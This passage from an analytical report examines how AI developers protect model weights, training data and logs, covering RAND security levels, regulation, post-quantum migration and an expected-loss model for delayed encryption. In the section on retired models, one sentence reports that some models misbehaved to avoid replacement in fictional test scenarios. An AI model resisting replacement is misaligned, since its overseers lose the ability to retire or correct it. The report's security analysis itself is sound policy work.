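Most discussion of how well developers should protect weights uses five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024 after interviewing about 30 experts. RAND defined each level by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, a record of who opened the weights |
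| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | 256-bit encryption, managed keys, weights only on servers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores, software that won't hand over the weights, joint approval of copies |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware caps on output, confidential computing |
| 5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | An isolated network or special hardware, at most 50 gigabytes a month leaving the network, keys that nobody can recover if lost |

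RAND offered the levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Level 5 was not achievable in 2024, and RAND expected that some of the measures it requires might take five years to develop.

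The levels are less useful against an adversary who can wait. The RSA-wrapped backup would probably pass an inspection at level 2, because the weights have 256-bit encryption and the private key is in suitable hardware. An inspector concerned with decryption in 2036 would also have to check how the encryption key was wrapped.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues turns level 5 into specific requirements. They wrote it for a non-profit task force that wants leading developers to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The first draft concentrates on buildings and chips because these take years to plan.

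Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive weights in enclaves, isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave, and anything larger would travel on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers 2 terabytes in a day moves data at an average of about 185 megabits per second. That is fast enough to deliver a finished model but far too slow for training one model across several sites, where machines exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule might make such training infeasible, and ask whether long-distance lines can ever be secure enough to relax it.

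Ordinary traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, to protect against a flaw in one supplier's product. If both devices used the same kind of key exchange, a mathematical break in it would defeat both, so a buyer should check that the key exchange methods differ as well as the suppliers.

The cap may also conflict with oversight. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Investigators often need that reasoning, so the developer would have to store logs of it inside the enclave and let investigators review them there.

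The task force doubts that private companies can manage this alone, particularly the vetting of staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the necessary authority and capabilities, such as counterintelligence support, and that the market does not reward companies enough for protection at this level. This lack of reward resembles the hospital's problem, in which the custodian pays for protection and other people bear most of the loss.

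### What developers promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its current protections, which it calls ASL-3. The policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons or could automate AI research, but it does not commit Anthropic to that level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now considers some of its earlier commitments sensible only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

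That reasoning partly applies to weights, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal a similar one from a rival. It applies much less to logs and private training data. No rival holds the genetic test result that a man gave to one company's agent, so protecting it is worthwhile whatever other companies do.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap, which aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The company has not published the full list, partly to avoid helping attackers. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its more experimental security research from May to September. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, although the level 5 draft depends on them. Several security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to that draft, which suggests that the disagreement is more about timing and cost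 than whether isolation works.

Another of the roadmap's goals is to centralise records of all critical AI development work by January 2027, so that AI systems can search them for theft or sabotage. This should help catch insiders, but it also creates a new collection of logs that would be very valuable to a thief.

### The move to post-quantum encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI aim to complete their own migration in the first half of 2027, after previously expecting it to take several more years. They plan to finish migrating critical systems earlier but did not specify which ones. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, agreed with the American agencies that the new weaknesses are not an immediate threat.

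The data a developer sends before it completes the migration matters more than the completion date. Suppose it sends updated weights to ten data centres every week for 30 weeks using the old key exchange. An adversary could record all 300 transfers, and finishing on time in June 2027 would protect none of them. The developer could reduce that number at once by moving these few connections to hybrid key exchange first, or by sending the largest files on encrypted drives. Weight transfers are easier to change than public websites because the developer usually controls the software at both ends.

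### Keeping retired models

Deleting old models leaves less to steal, but Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The company wants to keep old models available for research and possibly for users who miss them. It also reports that some models misbehaved to avoid replacement in tests using fictional scenarios, and it considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

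Storing retired models is the cheap part of keeping them. At the earlier cloud price of $12.16 per terabyte per year, storing 20 models of 2 terabytes each would cost about $490 a year. But the developer also has to protect them for decades, during which people may find better ways to extract the private text that the weights retain. Since a retired model serves no customers, its weights can at least stay on disconnected drives.

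The promise also changes how the developer should handle keys. RAND's level 5 calls for keys that nobody can recover, but losing such a key would destroy a model that the developer has promised to preserve. The developer can instead split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it, and keep the parts in separate safes. If each part has a 10% chance of being lost over the years, the chance of losing the key is under 1%, and a thief has to open three safes. With the standard method of splitting, two parts reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power the thief has, so no later advance in mathematics weakens the protection.

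Anthropic's promise covers only the company's lifetime. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might press for a sale of the archive.

### What the law requires for weights

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its voluntary code of practice also agree to keep a register of all stored copies of unreleased weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and hold the keys in protected hardware. They must protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, so the duty has no fixed end for a company that does neither.

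The code makes an exception for any model that is less capable than one whose weights are free to download. Most retired models will soon qualify, if they don't already. The exception makes sense for a model's abilities, since anyone can download a more capable model, but not for private text that the weights may retain. European data protection law would still apply to that text.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that knew about a theft would not have to report it under this rule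 if the thief only stored the file. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would count the theft itself as an incident, which is a better rule for copies that may do harm only years later.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued an export control rule that went further. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to most countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. That left only general restrictions, such as those on exports that support foreign weapons programmes.

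Under an older provision of the export rules, sending unclassified technical data abroad does not count as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end with approved methods and avoids storing it in certain countries. This rests on the assumption that someone without the key has received nothing, which is true when the data is sent but may not be ten years later.

### The burden on researchers, auditors and small developers

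Strict controls most hinder researchers who study how models work, because they need to examine the models' internals. RAND observes that much of the popular software for this research gives users full access to the weights and so would not meet its level 3. It describes an alternative that lets researchers run any code in a secure environment, with a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, would generate 3.3 megabytes of these numbers per token. Exporting all of them would use up the month's quota after about 300 tokens, less than a page of text. Researchers would have to do their analysis inside the environment and take out only the results.

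Restricting access to the weights also limits outside auditors. RAND's level 3 bars third-party services from the weights, and most evaluators already work through an interface. The tests on Llama 3.1 showed that fine-tuning can recover text that a chat version does not output, so an auditor who can only send prompts may miss private data that a thief could extract. The developer can invite auditors to run their tests in its secure environment. This protects the weights but makes the audit slower, and less independent because the developer controls the equipment.

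For small companies, the main obstacle is staff. RAND's level 3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and level 4 requires about 100 people. A start-up with 50 employees would need almost half of them working on security to meet level 3, and could not meet level 4. Lawmakers have mostly responded with exemptions, such as SB 53's revenue threshold, and Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

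Such exemptions are reasonable for weights that are no better than a free model's, but harder to justify for logs, because a small company can hold very sensitive ones, as the operator of Chat & Ask AI did. Several of the controls that matter most for logs are cheap. A company with five employees can delete old conversations, use a cloud provider's hardware to hold its keys, and switch on hybrid key exchange where its software supports it.

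## Whether acting early pays for weights, data and logs

Storage controls take money and staff time, so a developer has to decide which to start this year and which can wait. It can begin by estimating how much harm a year's delay would do. That harm differs widely between weights, training data and logs, even when all three cross the same cable.

### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose a developer can move a connection to hybrid key exchange now or a year from now. If it waits, an adversary may record whatever crosses the connection in the meantime. The expected loss from waiting is

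Expected loss = *q* × *p* × *V*(*z*)

Here *q* is the chance that an adversary takes a copy during the year, *p* is the chance that the copy becomes readable, *z* is the number of years until it becomes readable, and *V*(*z*) is the harm the contents can still do at that point. Acting now is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it prevents. The harm should include other people's losses, or the developer will neglect its users' secrets for the same reason the hospital neglected its patients' secrets.

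A developer that must migrate eventually will pay for the work whether it acts now or later, so only the extra cost of doing it sooner counts against acting early. Doing a $20 million upgrade a year earlier adds $1 million in financing at 5% interest, plus any overtime and disruption the earlier date causes.

All figures here are illustrative. Let *q* be 10%, *p* 50% and *z* four years. If a model's weights are worth $10 billion and their value halves every six months, they will be worth about $39 million after four years. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × $39 million, or about $2 million. If their value halves every two years instead, they will be worth $2.5 billion after four years, and the expected loss is $125 million.

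Suppose a collection of private training data could do $1 billion of harm, and that this amount falls evenly to zero over 50 years. After four years $920 million remains, so the expected loss is $46 million. The data starts at a tenth of the value of the weights, but delay costs more for the data if the value of the weights halves in less than about 14 months.

The table shows how the results change with the date. In the top row the thief has a readable copy, so *p* is 100%.

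| Copy becomes readable | Weights, six-month half-life | Weights, two-year half-life | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| After 2 years | $31 million | $250 million | $48 million |
| After 4 years | $2 million | $125 million | $46 million |
| After 8 years | $8,000 | $31 million | $42 million |

A 50% chance of decryption at four years is much higher than quantum forecasts alone would support. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) fits two curves to the low and high ends of the 2025 survey by Mosca and Piani. The curves give a chance of about 5.5% and 16.6% that a quantum computer capable of the decryption will exist within four years, which would cut the expected loss for the data to $5 million or $15 million. The 50% estimate is reasonable only if one thinks the newly found weaknesses in current cryptography will probably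 lead to a practical attack.

An estimate that assumes a single date for the encryption breaking leaves out the chance that it breaks later. Including a 30% chance that it breaks in year 12 instead adds $23 million to the expected loss for the data, but only $18 for weights with a six-month half-life.

The formula also assumes that the adversary doesn't already have the same material. If a developer has sent an unchanged dataset over a vulnerable connection every year for five years, there is a 41% chance that the adversary has recorded it at least once. A sixth year adds only 5.9 percentage points to that chance, and the cost of delay falls from $46 million to $27 million. This reduction doesn't apply to new patients' records or new models. In Shaw's model, 73–91% of the uncertainty about losses from later decryption comes from asset value and turnover (the share of that value that is new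 each year). Only 3–17% comes from the arrival date of the quantum computer. A developer that wants a better estimate should therefore probably find out what crosses each connection before consulting more forecasts of when a quantum computer will arrive.

### Three items from a log

A log has no single value to put into the formula, because the same connection might carry a user's password, a description of how the developer's monitor works, and a conversation about an illness.

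After four years, the password and the monitor description are probably worthless, although the description could still help an attacker if the developer based a new monitor on the old one's rules. The conversation could still do nearly as much harm as it could at the start. If exposure could have hurt the user for 40 years from that point, 36 of those years remain.

The order of urgency reverses if the stolen copy is readable. The thief can log in with the password within minutes, and an attacker can use the monitor description to avoid detection that day. The conversation may eventually do more harm, but responding immediately helps the user and the developer less because they cannot change its contents.

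One key exchange protects everything sent over the connection, so the developer doesn't need to add up the benefits of protecting each kind of data to decide about encryption. If protecting the conversations alone justifies an early upgrade, the same upgrade protects the passwords and monitor descriptions at no extra cost.

### Readable copies

For a readable copy, *z* is zero and the expected loss is *q* × *V*(0). At the same 10% chance of theft, that is $1 billion for the weights whatever their half-life, because the thief gets them at full value. This is the familiar reason to prevent theft, and it would hold even if nobody had ever recorded encrypted traffic.

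Some of the harm from a readable copy can still come later, for instance if better extraction methods recover private text from stolen weights. This is a reason to count the private text separately when estimating *V*, but doing so would seldom change the decision for a leading model, because the immediate loss is already so large.

### Waiting for better information

Environmental economists have studied a similar choice between acting now and learning more. In its work on cost–benefit analysis, the OECD describes quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real opportunity to learn.

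Both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) explains that money spent on pollution equipment can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favours waiting, but that some damage is permanent, which favours acting now. In one of his examples, a policy to stop emissions costs $2 billion. An ordinary cost–benefit calculation would approve it once each ton of accumulated pollutant did $16 of damage a year. The damage is now $20 but could rise or fall, and Pindyck finds that the government should wait until it reaches $32. If the pollutant never dispersed, the threshold under his formula would fall to about $21.

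Once someone has recorded medical files, nobody can take the copy back, and time does little to make it harmless. The harm from copied weights is more likely to fade within a few years, so a developer that waits too long to protect transfers of weights does less lasting damage.

Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something from it. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2017) describes an earlier proposal by Gordon and colleagues that companies spend part of their security budget and hold back the rest until a breach shows where they need it. This is reasonable for fraud, which victims usually notice. But a passive tap leaves no trace, so a year with no detected breach is almost no evidence about *q*. By the time decrypted files appear, the adversary may have years of recordings. Simon Baradziej, whom Shaw cites, observes that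 in these conditions waiting reduces the payoff it normally preserves.

In a year, a developer could still learn a good deal about the other inputs, including perhaps which algorithms the undisclosed weaknesses affect. More certified products should also be on sale. Suppose special encryption hardware costs $60 million, and there is a 50% chance that new rules will force the developer to replace it within a year. Waiting avoids an expected waste of $30 million. For the training data, that is less than the $46 million cost of waiting, so the developer should buy the hardware now. For weights with a six-month half-life, the developer should wait, because waiting costs only $2 million.

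An organization may have a cheaper option, such as sending the data on encrypted drives until the rules are settled. It hardly needs to calculate whether acting early pays for software it can easily change later, because little of the money it spends is at risk.

*GAUGE* (2026) treats post-quantum migration as the same kind of timing problem, in which an organisation should act once the estimated chance of a break passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how long the data must stay secret, so a single deadline such as NIST's 2035 date leaves a medical archive at more risk than a set of invoices.

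### Insiders and present intrusions

A head of security with a fixed budget could object that insiders and stolen passwords are more pressing than a recording that may never become readable. For weights, this is usually right. Later decryption is the larger threat only if the yearly chance of losing a readable copy is below

*q* × *p* × *V*(*z*)/*V*(0)

With the illustrative figures, this limit is 0.02% for weights with a six-month half-life, 1.25% for weights with a two-year half-life and 4.6% for the training data. The starting value cancels out, so people can apply the test without agreeing on what an AI model is worth. Shaw proves a similar result for a more detailed model. No leading developer is likely to have reduced the yearly chance of losing readable weights to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A yearly chance below 4.6% is plausible for a private dataset on a few well-guarded machines.

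Spending on the larger threat doesn't always save the most per dollar, though. Suppose better monitoring of staff costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance of losing readable weights from 2% to 1.5%. That saves an expected $50 million, or $2.50 for every dollar spent. If moving the ten connections that carry the weights to hybrid key exchange a year early costs an extra $200,000 and prevents a $2 million loss, it saves $10 per dollar. The developer should do both, and should not delay the key exchange until the monitoring is in place.

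Further spending on the same problem usually brings smaller returns. The Gordon-Loeb model, which Krutilla et al. (2021) call foundational, links security spending to the expected damage from breaches. For example, if a $10 million control stops 90% of the recordings of the training data, it saves $41 million. Stopping the rest with a second $10 million control could save at most $4.6 million, so the second $10 million would be better spent on guarding against insiders.

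Many official and commercial methods for planning the migration can't be used to compare it with other spending. R Street Institute's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in the United States* recommends setting priorities by the sensitivity of the data, the importance of the system and the difficulty of the change. Help Net Security's *A new framework helps banks sort urgent post-quantum crypto work* describes a framework that scores each factor from one to three and averages the scores. Such methods can help a bank decide which system to migrate first, but the bank can't use an average score of 2.3 to decide whether to migrate that system or hire another fraud investigator.

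Shaw ranks the risks of ordinary breaches and later decryption on one list, in dollars per year, and tries this on four public software systems. For off-site backups of medical records, the yearly cost of delay was $100,000 from ordinary breaches and $431,600 from later decryption. Including later decryption moved the backups from eighth place to fourth. In a national identity system, it moved packets of registration data that must stay secret for 50 years from sixth place to first. In the banking system, the order did not change. When Shaw varied the inputs, the identity system was the only one in which later decryption changed the order more than a disagreement between two analysts would.

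These results support the sceptic about most assets, but not about long-lived records that few people attack directly. They also favour planning the ordinary fixes and the migration together. Finishing all of one before starting the other cost 27–150% more than the best possible order, while working from a single list cost at most 10% more. Shaw took the inputs from public documentation and his own judgement, and no data on actual losses confirm them, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

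Some controls help against both theft today and decryption later, so the developer doesn't have to choose which to address. Deleting old logs and keeping fewer copies of the weights leave less to steal or decrypt. Turning off the old TLS mode in which one RSA key can decrypt every session also helps against both, and Blanco-Romero and colleagues find that it doesn't reduce performance. AES-256 encryption with the key stored in separate hardware helps against both too, provided no vulnerable key exchange or key wrap exposes the key.

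Hybrid key exchange is more specialised. It protects data against a tap on the cable, which joint approval for copying weights does not, but it doesn't stop an employee from copying files. Its advantage is that it usually costs little.

### Collection that nobody can see

The other serious objection is that a threat nobody can observe could justify any expense. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this problem affects computer security in general. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Nothing can therefore disprove a claim that a measure is necessary, so organisations keep adding measures and have no good way to rank or drop them. For example, Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that does not refute the claim that someone will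 guess it.

*Irrelevant carrots and non-existent sticks* (2025) reports on workshops about the move to post-quantum cryptography. Nobody in the workshops asked whether to migrate at all, and participants often gave the threat to stored traffic as their reason for migrating.

The expected-loss formula caps the spending that secrecy can justify, because *q*, the chance that an adversary records the weights, can't exceed 100%. Even at 100%, a year's delay would cost only about $20 million with a six-month half-life. The risk of later decryption therefore could not justify spending $100 million to build a separate network for the weights a year earlier. The risk of ordinary theft might justify it, but the developer would have to show that the network would prevent enough theft.

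Anyone who proposes a control should say which figures would change their mind. The table shows these figures for a control that costs an extra $10 million to install a year early and prevents the whole loss. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at their illustrative values.

| Input | Weights, six-month half-life: wait, unless | Weights, two-year half-life: act, unless | Training data: act, unless |
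|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a recording, *q* | Above 51% | Below 0.8% | Below 2.2% |
| Chance of decryption, *p* | No value is high enough | Below 4% | Below 11% |
| Years until decryption, *z* | Under 2.8 | Over 11.3 | Over 40 |
| Starting value or harm | Above $51 billion | Below $0.8 billion | Below $217 million |

For weights, the choice between the first two columns depends on the half-life, and it changes at about eight and a half months. Outsiders can check the half-life better than most of the other inputs, because each new free model shows how quickly older closed models are losing their lead. For training data, the weakest input is the chance of a recording. Spending $10 million pays off if that chance is 10% but not if it is 2%, and no public evidence can distinguish between the two. If acting early costs only $200,000, it pays off for training data as long as the chance is above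 0.04%.

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. A developer could claim that someone with a full recording and the secret from the elliptic-curve exchange still can't read the weights, then give both to a test team. If the team can read the weights, the claim is false. The test would reveal a connection that had fallen back on the older method unnoticed, though it can't show whether anyone outside is recording.

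Herley also considers waste less serious when most of the cost is incurred only once, giving the design of a key exchange as an example. Installing hybrid key exchange is mostly a one-time cost, so a developer can reasonably do it on weak evidence. Making researchers work inside a restricted environment takes up their time every day, so it needs stronger evidence, which developers should look for in thefts of readable files.
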